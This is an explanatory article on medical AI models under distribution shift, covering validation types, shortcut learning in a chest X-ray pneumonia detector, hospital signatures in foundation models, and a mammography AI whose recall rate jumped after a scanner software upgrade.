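# Medical AI under distribution shift when the training data are unavailable, and why it must be validated before clinical use

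## What distribution shift, source-free training and validation mean

A medical AI model is a program that turns a scan, a photograph or a patient's record into a score for some disease. Developers train it on data from past patients whose diagnoses are already known, and it tends to work best on similar patients and equipment. If its accuracy drops when another hospital uses it, researchers usually blame *distribution shift*, which is any difference between the data used to train the model and the data it now receives.

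The natural way to fix a model that performs poorly on new patients is to retrain it on the original data plus data from some of those patients. In medicine this is often impossible because privacy law, among other things, prevents hospitals from sharing the patient records used for training. *Source-free adaptation* means trying to fix the model without those records. *Validation* means testing the model on patients whose true diagnoses are known, so that a hospital can find out whether the fix worked or whether the model needed one at all.

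Suppose hospital A runs a specialist skin-cancer clinic. Its dermatologists have photographed several thousand suspicious moles through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier pressed against the skin, and then removed each mole so that a pathologist could examine it under a microscope. Every case therefore has an image, X, and a label, Y, which is either melanoma or harmless. These labelled cases are the *source data*. Engineers at A use them to train a model that gives each new image a score between 0 and 1, meant to be the probability of melanoma. Later, hospital B, where family doctors send anyone with a mole that worries them, wants to use the same model. B's images, with or, more often, without labels, are the *target data*.

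### How good the model is at hospital A

The engineers set aside some of A's patients before training and run the model on them afterwards. To turn the model's scores into decisions, they need a *threshold*, the score above which the model raises an alert, here a recommendation to remove the mole. *Sensitivity* is the share of melanomas that the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless moles that it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

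A patient with an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right, which neither sensitivity nor specificity measures. The *positive predictive value* measures this as the share of alerts that turn out to be melanomas. In *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating diagnostic AI, Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026) distinguish sensitivity and specificity, which start from the patient's true condition, from predictive values, which start from the model's output.

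The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) requires no threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random melanoma above a random harmless mole, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, even though the scores could no longer be read as risks. *Calibration*, which the AUROC does not measure, is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 moles with a score near 0.3 should be melanomas.

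A model's calibration can worsen even when its AUROC does not. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes data on 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The AUROC of EuroSCORE, a formula for the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, showed no systematic decline and stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, but its calibration got steadily worse. By the end, the average predicted risk was 7.6%, while 2.8% of patients died.

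Some models draw outlines instead of giving a score. If A's engineers also wanted the model to trace the edge of the mole, they would compare its outline with a dermatologist's using the *Dice score*, which is twice the area the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines.

### What can change on the way to hospital B

Statisticians describe each hospital by a joint distribution, P(X,Y), which says how often each combination of image and diagnosis turns up there. Distribution shift means that P(X,Y) at B differs from P(X,Y) at A. That alone is no help to anyone who has to fix the model, but the joint distribution splits into factors, and it does so in two ways:

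P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y)

The model estimates P(Y|X), the probability of melanoma given the image. P(X|Y) describes what melanomas and harmless moles look like in the images, and P(Y) is how common each is. The right fix depends on which of these changed and why.

Suppose that B owns a different make of dermatoscope with a warmer light, so the same skin looks different in its images. This is *acquisition shift*, a change in how images or measurements are made. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes it as a change in P(X|Z), where Z is a third variable for the patient's actual anatomy. The paper's example is a prostate cancer model trained on images from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scanner and then used with conventional 1.5-tesla machines.

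Other researchers classify a new scanner differently. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, call it "covariate shift", in which P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, mention scanners under both covariate shift and "conditional shift", in which P(X|Y) changes. If B's dermatoscope blurs the fine pigment pattern that reveals a melanoma, the same pixels imply a different probability of melanoma at each hospital, so P(Y|X) has changed and the covariate shift assumption is false. Defining acquisition shift by its cause avoids that assumption.

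*Prevalence shift* is a change in how common the disease is among the patients tested. P(Y) changes, but P(X|Y) stays fixed because melanomas look the same as before. Suppose 20% of the moles at A's specialist clinic are melanomas, compared with 2% at B. Real sites also differ, though less drastically. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases at Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University. If the model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at both A and B, we can count what happens to 1,000 patients.

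| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital A (20% melanoma) | Hospital B (2% melanoma) |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas | 200 | 20 |
| Melanomas flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Harmless moles | 800 | 980 |
| Harmless moles flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 of 260, about 69% | 18 of 116, about 16% |

With the same model, roughly two in three alerts are right at A, but only about one in six at B. *AETHER* shows a similar drop for a smartphone video system that monitors the blood supply of transplanted tissue. The system's positive predictive value was 0.71 in a group where 24% of patients had the complication. At a more realistic 5%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 0.29.

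The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same at B as at A, but they may not be. B's melanomas could be earlier and fainter than A's. Van Calster and colleagues report an ovarian cancer study in which 26% of tumours at specialist cancer centres were malignant, compared with 10% at other hospitals. The models separated malignant from benign tumours better at the specialist centres, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95, against 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere. The 16% figure therefore accounts only for the change in prevalence. The true figure at B could be lower, or it could be higher if B's harmless moles are easier to classify.

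Prevalence shift upsets the scores as well as the alerts. Before anyone looks at the image, the odds of melanoma are 1 to 4 at A and 1 to 49 at B, about twelve times lower. Bayes' rule carries that factor straight through to the answer: an image that deserves a score of 50% at A deserves about 7.5% at B. (Roschewitz and colleagues define prevalence shift with P(Y|X) held fixed, and on that definition the sum does not work. Castro and colleagues and Abdelsamea and colleagues both hold P(X|Y) fixed, as here.)

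Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of prevalence shift on 30 medical image tasks in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They trained a model for each task and then varied how unequal the classes were in the test patients, up to ten to one. Calibration generally worsened as the gap from the development data grew, and thresholds tuned on the development data did not carry over. The AUROC did not reveal these problems because it ignores prevalence. Their remedy rescales the scores using an estimate of the local prevalence and needs no labelled local patients. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, a simpler correction of the same kind, based on the model's published training prevalence, cut the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 0.251 to 0.014 across twelve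 outputs. Recalibration on local labels still did better where local prevalence was furthest from that of the training data. Godau and colleagues' method assumes that only the prevalence has changed, and they call validation on the new site's actual data indispensable.

The remaining kind is *concept shift*, a change in how the same input relates to the disease. For example, B's pathologists might adopt new criteria under which some borderline moles that A's pathologists called harmless count as melanoma. The same image then has a different correct label, so P(Y|X) has changed, and a correction factor calculated from two prevalences will not fix it. Abdelsamea and colleagues call this the most severe form of shift. Castro and colleagues discuss a closely related problem, in which centres apply slightly different grading rules, and see no clear solution without explicit assumptions about what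 changed. Someone may have to relabel part of the data. If only the labels have changed, B cannot detect the shift from unlabelled images, however many it collects.

In real hospitals, several of these changes tend to occur together, and they can look alike. A dim lamp that lowers every score looks like a drop in melanomas. If B's engineers correct for that supposed drop, they make matters worse. This is why Roschewitz and colleagues argue that detecting a shift is not enough without identifying its type. In their tests on mammograms, with 250 examinations, comparing the model's outputs detected only 25% of scanner changes. Comparing image features detected at least 80%, unless the network that extracted them was untrained. The procedure has no category for concept shift, however, and it needs a reference set (1,000 examinations for the mammograms), which a hospital that received only the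 model does not have.

### Four situations that people call "without source data"

Suppose the model performs worse than expected at B and the staff want it fixed without A's data. People use the phrase "without source data" for at least four situations, which leave B with quite different options.

B may have received the model itself, including its weights (the numbers set during training), but none of A's images. B's engineers can then continue training the model. This is source-free adaptation proper, which *Robust Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Medical Image Segmentation based on Curriculum Learning* (2025) describes as adapting a model to target domains without using the source data. B usually has no labels either, so the engineers use the model's own predictions, called *pseudo-labels*, instead. Adapting the model while it is in use, on each incoming case or batch, is called *test-time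 adaptation*.

Alternatively, A and B may train a model together from the start using federated learning. Each hospital keeps its patients' data on its own computers and shares only updates to the weights. The data are still available for training, because each hospital computes its updates from its own images and labels.

People who once had the data can also lose them. A might want to update its model after five years, having deleted the old cases when the permitted storage period ended. Training only on recent cases can erase abilities the model gained from the old ones, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. If A also deleted the old test cases, it will have trouble noticing this loss.

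Or B buys a product that takes an image and returns a score, or perhaps only an alert. The manufacturer may well have the training data and be able to retrain the model, but B sees neither the data nor the weights. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* lists proprietary restrictions on code and training data among the reasons outsiders cannot replicate published medical AI. B can still change the threshold if the product allows it. It can also correct the scores for prevalence if the manufacturer discloses how common the disease was in the training data and the scores were reasonably well calibrated. The fuller method of Godau and colleagues works on any closed model that outputs scores, but someone has to fit it on labelled development data, and B has none.

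In all four situations, B can still test the model without A's data. The test requires only the model's outputs for some of B's own patients whose diagnoses are known.

### What counts as validation

Castro and colleagues point out that in machine learning a "validation set" often means cases that developers use during training to tune the model. A clinician who reads that a model "was validated" may think it has passed a much stronger test. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting prediction models, avoids the word and uses "evaluation data" for data from the patients on whom researchers measure performance.

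*Internal validation* tests a model on the population that supplied its training data, as A's engineers did with the patients they set aside. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, reject the common practice of calling the two halves of a random split independent, since both come from the same source. Validation is still internal when the data come from several hospitals if the researchers shuffle all the patients together before splitting them. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of tools that predict difficult gallbladder operations, classes such studies as internal for that reason.

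*Temporal validation* uses A's patients from a later period. It can detect *drift*, the shift that builds up after a model goes into use. Van Calster and colleagues count temporal validation as external validation, whereas *Deep learning to predict emergency department revisit using static and dynamic features* places it between internal and external. A model can pass it without being tested outside hospital A, so passing does not show that the model will work at B.

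*External validation*, in the stricter sense, tests a fixed model on labelled patients from an institution that supplied no training data, say a hospital C. The model has to stay fixed because resetting the threshold on C's patients and then reporting accuracy on those same patients is tuning again. Even good results at C are limited evidence of how the model will perform at B. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model for the risk of dying in hospital with Covid-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients across 16 countries. The pooled AUROC was 0.77, but the expected range in a new place was 0.63 to 0.87. The expected range for the ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital might see about a quarter of the predicted deaths or nearly twice as many.

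A model therefore needs *local validation*, a test on labelled patients from the hospital that is going to use it. Van Calster and colleagues recommend this before any model goes into use at a specific location. They quote a rule of thumb that external validation studies need at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. Hospital A, with 20% melanomas, could reach that with 500 to 1,000 patients, but B, with 2%, would need 5,000 to 10,000. Representative labels are also hard to get, because doctors biopsy a mole only when it looks suspicious. As Castro and colleagues note, biopsied moles do not represent moles in general. To count the melanomas that the model missed, B would have to follow up the patients whose moles were not removed.

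B can do much of this on stored images. In a *silent trial*, it runs the model on live patients but hides the output from clinicians, so care doesn't change. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "shadow trial" and "silent evaluation" among the other names for this. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends a silent trial between local validation and real use, because it also shows whether the data arrive intact and whether the model fits into the working day. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported the AUROC or similar figures, but far fewer described how they had checked the outputs against what was actually wrong with the patients. Without that check, B would learn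 how many alerts to expect each day but not how many were right.

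## A change of hospital: the pneumonia detector that recognised where an X-ray was taken

By 2018 researchers had published neural networks that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, but had tested them on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether such a network also works at other hospitals. As far as they knew, they were the first to do this for any neural network that reads X-rays.

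The study used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a patient care network in Indiana. The pneumonia label was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) than at NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%, or 39 images). Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines on the wards, which staff use for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The software that extracted Mount Sinai's labels from radiologists' reports also counted pneumonia as present when the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility. The gap is therefore partly a real difference in prevalence and partly a difference in what the label meant.

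The team rebuilt CheXNet, a published pneumonia detector, and trained it on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, and on both together. They kept a fifth of the patients at each of those two hospitals for testing and used all the Indiana images for external validation. These are the AUROCs:

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
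| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained at a single hospital did worse at the other one. Both also scored slightly lower in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained, but with only 39 pneumonia cases in Indiana, that difference could be due to chance. The network trained on both hospitals appeared much better, scoring 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals combined, but its score fell to 0.815 in Indiana. Surprisingly, it also scored only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested on each of the two hospitals' patients separately.

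The drop in performance in Indiana looks worse when measured in false alarms than in AUROC. The researchers reset the threshold on each test set so that the network caught about 95% of pneumonia cases. The jointly trained network correctly cleared 71% of the X-rays without pneumonia from the pooled hospitals, but only 23% of those from Indiana. It caught 38 of the 39 cases in Indiana but raised about 2,900 false alarms.

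### Why recognising the hospital helps

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital system that an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. The metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right helped reveal the source, but the network did not need it. When they divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions per image, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% probability. They suspected that the network was picking up subtle differences in how hospitals capture, process or compress their images.

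A pneumonia network can pick up the same cues. In the pooled data, the odds of pneumonia are about 1 to 2 for a Mount Sinai image and about 1 to 82 for an NIH image. Training adjusts the network's weights to improve its predictions, and using the shape of a metal token to tell the hospitals apart improves them a great deal.

The AUROC, which compares random pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, shows how much there is to gain. In the pooled test set, about 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from NIH. Now take a crude rule that ignores the lungs and scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image:

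- In about 74% of pairs, the ill patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, so the rule is right.
- In about 25% of pairs, both patients are from the same hospital. The rule gives a tie, which counts as half.
- In the remaining 2% or so, the rule is wrong.

That gives an AUROC of about 0.86. When Zech and colleagues applied this rule to the real test set, they got 0.861, higher than any of their networks achieved within a single hospital.

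The same calculation accounts for the puzzling 0.931. If we keep the crude rule but use the jointly trained network to rank pairs from the same hospital, where its AUROCs were 0.805 and 0.733, the total is 0.93. In other words, the network scored about as well as a mediocre pneumonia detector that could also tell the two hospitals apart. Telling hospitals apart doesn't help in Indiana, where all the patients belong to one hospital system. It could even do harm if some Indiana images happen to look like Mount Sinai's for reasons unrelated to disease.

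These results do not prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital to make its predictions, because a separate network identified the hospitals. To test this, the researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% in every set. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
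|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the two training hospitals, the network did about equally well on their X-rays and on Indiana's. The more the two hospitals' pneumonia rates differed, the better it scored on their X-rays and the wider the gap with Indiana became. This happened whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so easier cases at Mount Sinai can't explain it. The differences among the five Indiana scores are less certain than the gap, because their margins of error overlap.

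The problem can also occur when a model is trained and used at a single hospital. Another of the team's networks distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The team later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white inverted. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the machine was again a clue to the diagnosis.

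### Why a held-out test set misses it

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines *shortcuts* as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. The pneumonia detector is one of its examples. Another is a toy case in which a network had to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new images with the same layout, but when the shapes changed places, it did no better than guessing. It had learned to use position, which worked as well as shape on the training images.

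A held-out test set provides only internal validation, because its patients follow the same joint distribution as the training patients. If Mount Sinai's token is correlated with pneumonia in the training images, it is also correlated with pneumonia in the test images, so a rule that relies on it performs as well in testing as in training. Adding more test patients from the same hospitals would only make the estimate of this misleading score more precise.

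Relying on a shortcut is different from overfitting, where a model fits accidental details of its training patients and then does badly on any new ones. Researchers can detect overfitting with a held-out test set, but to detect a shortcut they need patients in whom the cue and the disease no longer go together. Another hospital is often the easiest place to find them.

Some shortcuts go unnoticed even when a network is tested on X-rays from many hospitals. Zech and colleagues mention collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tubes could do well in such a test and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

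### Covid-19 models trained on two separate collections

In the pneumonia data, each hospital had some patients with the disease and some without, so Zech and colleagues could balance them. Developers of Covid-19 detectors often could not do this. In some of their training sets, all the X-rays with Covid-19 came from one collection and all the X-rays without it came from another, so a network could get every case right by recognising the collection. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington call this "worst-case confounding". Janizek points out that the methods researchers use against weaker associations do not work when the association is perfect.

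The three researchers trained networks on a dataset built like those in the published papers. According to the university's Allen School (2021), the networks stayed accurate on held-out images from that dataset, but their accuracy fell by half on images from elsewhere. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team created and audited hundreds of models, so a single unlucky training run cannot explain the drop. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the predictions highlighted text markers, corners of the image and the diaphragm, sometimes instead of the lungs.

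DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the second dataset. They expected it to contain fewer shortcuts because its images all came from one region, but these networks also did worse on outside data. At least one of the published models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though it is unclear whether anyone used it on patients. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, partly because doctors usually diagnose Covid-19 with a laboratory test.

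### How often models do worse elsewhere

Losses like those in the pneumonia and Covid-19 examples are common among radiology algorithms. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies that had tested such algorithms on external data. Of the 86 algorithms, 70 (81%) did worse on external data than on internal data. Performance fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms (49%), including 21 (24% of the total) for which it fell by at least 0.10. AuntMinnie's news report *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* gives these as changes in AUROC and adds that about 47% of the algorithms changed little in either direction and about 5% improved by 0.05 or more.

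These figures exclude algorithms that nobody tested externally, and Yu and colleagues could not rule out publication bias, because developers whose models performed much worse at another hospital may not have published the results. The studies also used different measures of performance, and their external datasets were usually smaller. A good external result can also be misleading. Pearson's *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* describes a case in which the external data, a public set of breast ultrasound images, contained very straightforward examples.

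A second review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reports smaller losses. Performance fell by 6% on average in the 77 studies that allowed a comparison, and 78% of the studies reported a drop of 10% or less, but results ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss. Musa, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis*, report losses of 10 to 25% on new populations, but they selected 50 studies explicitly about this problem, so their range probably overstates the typical loss.

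A hospital about to use a model needs to know where in this range its own drop in performance will fall, and the published studies are not much help in predicting that. Yu and colleagues looked for study features associated with a larger or smaller drop and found none.

### Hospital signatures in large pretrained models

Developers now often start from a *foundation model*, a large network already trained on a huge collection of images, often without diagnoses. It turns each image into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. To detect a particular disease, developers need only train a small classifier on the embeddings of labelled images. If the embeddings record which hospital an image came from, every classifier built on them can use the hospital to predict disease, as the pneumonia detector did.

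Chest X-rays certainly still contain information about where they were taken. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a network trained to tell four public X-ray collections apart did so almost perfectly, whereas guessing would have been right 25% of the time. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) examined what remains in the embeddings of 18 public models, rather than in the images themselves. Most of these models were not built for chest X-rays. A simple linear classifier on the embeddings identified the scanner's manufacturer from 15 options with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 31.9% for always naming the most common one. It identified the institution from 37 options with 46.6% accuracy, compared with 20.3% for the same baseline.

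The signature does not always reduce accuracy. In one test, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues described each X-ray by its similarity to 1,024 reference X-rays and trained classifiers on images from a Boston hospital. The AUROC fell by 0.040 on the NIH's X-rays, by 0.077 on another American collection and by 0.151 on X-rays of children. It did not change significantly on two other collections.

Hospital signatures are stronger in pathology. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue slightly differently, which changes the slide's colour and texture but not the disease. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, found that the embeddings of ten public models predicted the medical centre more accurately than they predicted the cancer type. They traced classification errors to images of other cancer types from the same centre,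 so in those cases the shared hospital influenced the classification more than the difference in disease did.

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested 20 models on tissue from 34 centres and found the weakness in all of them, though to very different degrees. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, the hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88 to 98% accuracy. On lymph node slides from Camelyon, a public collection for tumour detection, the embeddings of a model called Phikon-v2 grouped first by hospital, while those of another, Virchow2, separated tumour from normal tissue first and hospitals second. In one example, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the classifier had associated with healthy tissue.

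One of the study's partners, the company Aignostics, develops pathology models and uses the benchmark to show that its newest one is robust. This is a reason to treat the rankings with some care, but de Jong and colleagues had already found strong signatures in all ten models they tested.

### Whether more varied training data solve the problem

One could object that these models were trained on images from too few hospitals. If the images came from hundreds of scanners and laboratories, the signature of any one of them would help little in predicting disease, and the model would have to rely on signs of the disease itself.

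There is good evidence that training on more varied data can make a model more robust. The network that Zech and colleagues trained on two hospitals had a higher AUROC in Indiana (0.815) than the networks trained on one (0.725 and 0.756), although 39 cases are too few to be sure. In pathology, BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more diverse data were among the most robust. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness across the 20 models, while *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (2025) concludes that the diversity of the data matters more than their volume. Adding a little variety late in the process can also help. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumours, foundation models performed better on new stains and scanners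 when the training included a small number of slides with varied staining.

But the signature shrinks without disappearing. This is because, as Kömen and colleagues explain, the usual methods for pretraining without labels are designed to capture any difference between images, whether in staining or in tissue. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) describes studies in which the features reflected centre and scanner more prominently than biology, whatever the scale of the training data. Virchow2 was an exception, as its embeddings separated images primarily by whether the tissue was tumour or normal, and secondarily by hospital. Geirhos and colleagues had noted in 2020 that even very large datasets contain systematic biases.

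Adding hospitals to the training data can also add a shortcut. When a network is trained only on NIH images, learning what a Mount Sinai image looks like doesn't help it predict pneumonia. Once the training set includes Mount Sinai's images, which show pneumonia far more often, the network can use the difference between the hospitals to make its predictions. In the experiment with five sets of patients, every set was equally varied, with 10,000 patients from each hospital, but only the set with equal prevalence produced a network that did as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. Training on varied hospitals therefore also requires that the disease be about equally common in each, or that the training method correct for the difference.

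Developers can also try to remove the signature after pretraining. Kömen and colleagues tested several methods, such as adjusting all slides to the same staining colours, and these reduced the errors without eliminating them. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reported that further training against stain and scanner differences raised every tested model's score on Kömen and colleagues' robustness index, which measures how far biology rather than technical differences shapes the embeddings. Scores rose by 0.048 to 0.366 and tended towards about 0.9, with little change in how well the embeddings separated types of tissue.

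This improves the embeddings, but a classifier built on them can still learn a shortcut if most of the ill patients in its training data come from one hospital. Someone with the training data can count the cases at each site and rebalance them, as Zech and colleagues did. A hospital that receives only the finished model cannot rebalance the data, and it cannot tell whether they were imbalanced unless the developer publishes the counts.

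## A change of scanner software: an AI reader of mammograms in Scotland

Zech and colleagues' pneumonia detector did worse at another hospital, but a model can also go wrong at the same site. In north-east Scotland, a software upgrade on the mammography machines roughly tripled the number of women an AI product would have flagged for further tests. The AI itself had not changed, and the radiologists noticed no difference in their own work.

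The British screening programme invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Two people read each woman's images, and a third settles disagreements. Women whose images look suspicious are invited back for more tests, which is called a *recall*, and the *recall rate* is the share of screened women who are recalled. Fewer than 1 in 100 women screened have cancer, so most of the reading time is spent on healthy women, and screening services would like an AI to take over one of the two readings.

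In *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) tested whether a commercial AI reader would work in a new place by running it on 55,916 past screening visits from NHS Grampian, the health service around Aberdeen. The product, Mia, made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, gives each visit a score between 0 and 1. Kheiron had already set the threshold at 0.1117 using other data. Some of the study's authors worked for Kheiron, but university researchers held the data and did the evaluation.

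Mia ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but the threshold was the problem. The table shows the results for the 45,444 visits that were not used to reset the threshold, which included 303 cancers that the screening service had found.

| | Women recalled | Cancers among them | Share of recalls with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, supplier's threshold | 21,929 (48.3%) | 298 (98.3%) | 1.4% |
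| Mia, local thresholds | 5,896 (13.0%) | 277 (91.4%) | 4.7% |
| First human reader | 2,446 (5.4%) | 261 (86.1%) | 10.7% |

At the supplier's threshold, Mia would have recalled women after 47.7% of all 55,916 visits. The screening service, which used two readers and a third to settle disagreements, recalled 5.0%.

### Two changes to the machines

Two separate changes produced these figures. The first was a different model of machine. All five Grampian machines were Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, but had never evaluated it on that model. Its earlier work had covered an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia.

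Another AI's recall rate differed between the same two machines. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 women from five British screening services. It recalled 6.3% of the women imaged on the Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of those imaged on the Selenia Dimensions.

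The second change became apparent only after Kheiron had set a new threshold of 0.2938 for Grampian. On four of the five machines, the recall rate at that threshold jumped on a particular date. Data stored with each image showed that the jumps coincided with a software upgrade from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate was 8.3–13.2% on the old version and 23.8–38.6% on the new one.

The upgrades took place on different dates, and Mia's recall rate for each upgraded machine jumped after that machine's upgrade, so a change in the women attending is an unlikely explanation. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, had no upgrade during the study. The first human reader's monthly recall rate hardly changed, ranging from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrades and from 2.5% to 7.9% after, and that reader's sensitivity was 85.4% before and 87.9% after. This is acquisition shift that nobody would have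 suspected from looking at the images. The upgrade brought several enhancements that may affect the images, but de Vries and colleagues could not say which of them caused the jump.

### How recalls can soar while the AUROC stays the same

Software inside a mammography machine adjusts contrast and sharpness before anyone sees the image. If an upgrade makes edges slightly crisper, a radiologist sees a sharper picture of the same breast, but a model that has learned to associate crisp edges with tumours may give every woman a higher score, whether or not she has cancer.

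Here are ten invented women, two of whom have cancer. The model recalls anyone with a score of 0.30 or more.

| Woman | Condition | Score before upgrade | Score after upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | healthy | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| B | healthy | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| C | healthy | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| D | healthy | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| E | healthy | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| F | healthy | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| G | healthy | 0.24 | 0.41 |
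| H | cancer | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| I | healthy | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| J | cancer | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Before the upgrade, the model recalls three women (H, I and J). Afterwards it recalls seven (D to J), and the four extra women are all healthy.

The AUROC is the same before and after the software change. There are 16 ways to pair a woman with cancer and a healthy woman, and the woman with cancer has the higher score in every pair except H and I, so the AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. B and C have swapped places, but both are healthy, so the swap doesn't affect the AUROC. If we raise the threshold to 0.45, the model again recalls only H, I and J.

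The effect can be even larger in real screening, because almost everyone screened is healthy and many healthy women have scores just below the threshold. A small upward shift in scores puts many of them above it.

It is less certain whether the scores kept their order after the upgrade in Grampian, because the study reports only one AUROC for the whole period. Pooling images from both software versions can distort that figure. In the example, the AUROC is 0.94 both before and after the upgrade, but 0.91 when all twenty scores are pooled.

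Kelly and colleagues provide better evidence. They tested Google's system on past images, then ran a silent trial at 12 screening sites in London in the winter of 2023–24. The AUROC, calculated for each breast, was 0.98 in both tests, which alone would have suggested that the system was ready for use. But in the first two weeks of the trial, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one of the two services and 12.3% at the other, where the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had chosen the thresholds using images from about 2016, and both the machines and the readers' habits had changed since.

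### Resetting the threshold

The remedy in both studies was *threshold calibration*, which means choosing a new threshold from local data. It goes like this:

1. Collect past mammograms from the machines now in use, along with what later happened to the women. Kheiron received 16,204 screens from Grampian. They included those of 200 women with confirmed cancer, 4,000 women who were still free of cancer at their next screening three years later, and 8,000 women who had no such confirmation.
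2. Run the unchanged model on these images and store the scores.
3. For each possible threshold, count how many women the model would recall and how many of the cancers would be among them.
4. Pick the threshold that comes closest to what the service wants, such as the highest sensitivity it can get without exceeding a certain recall rate.
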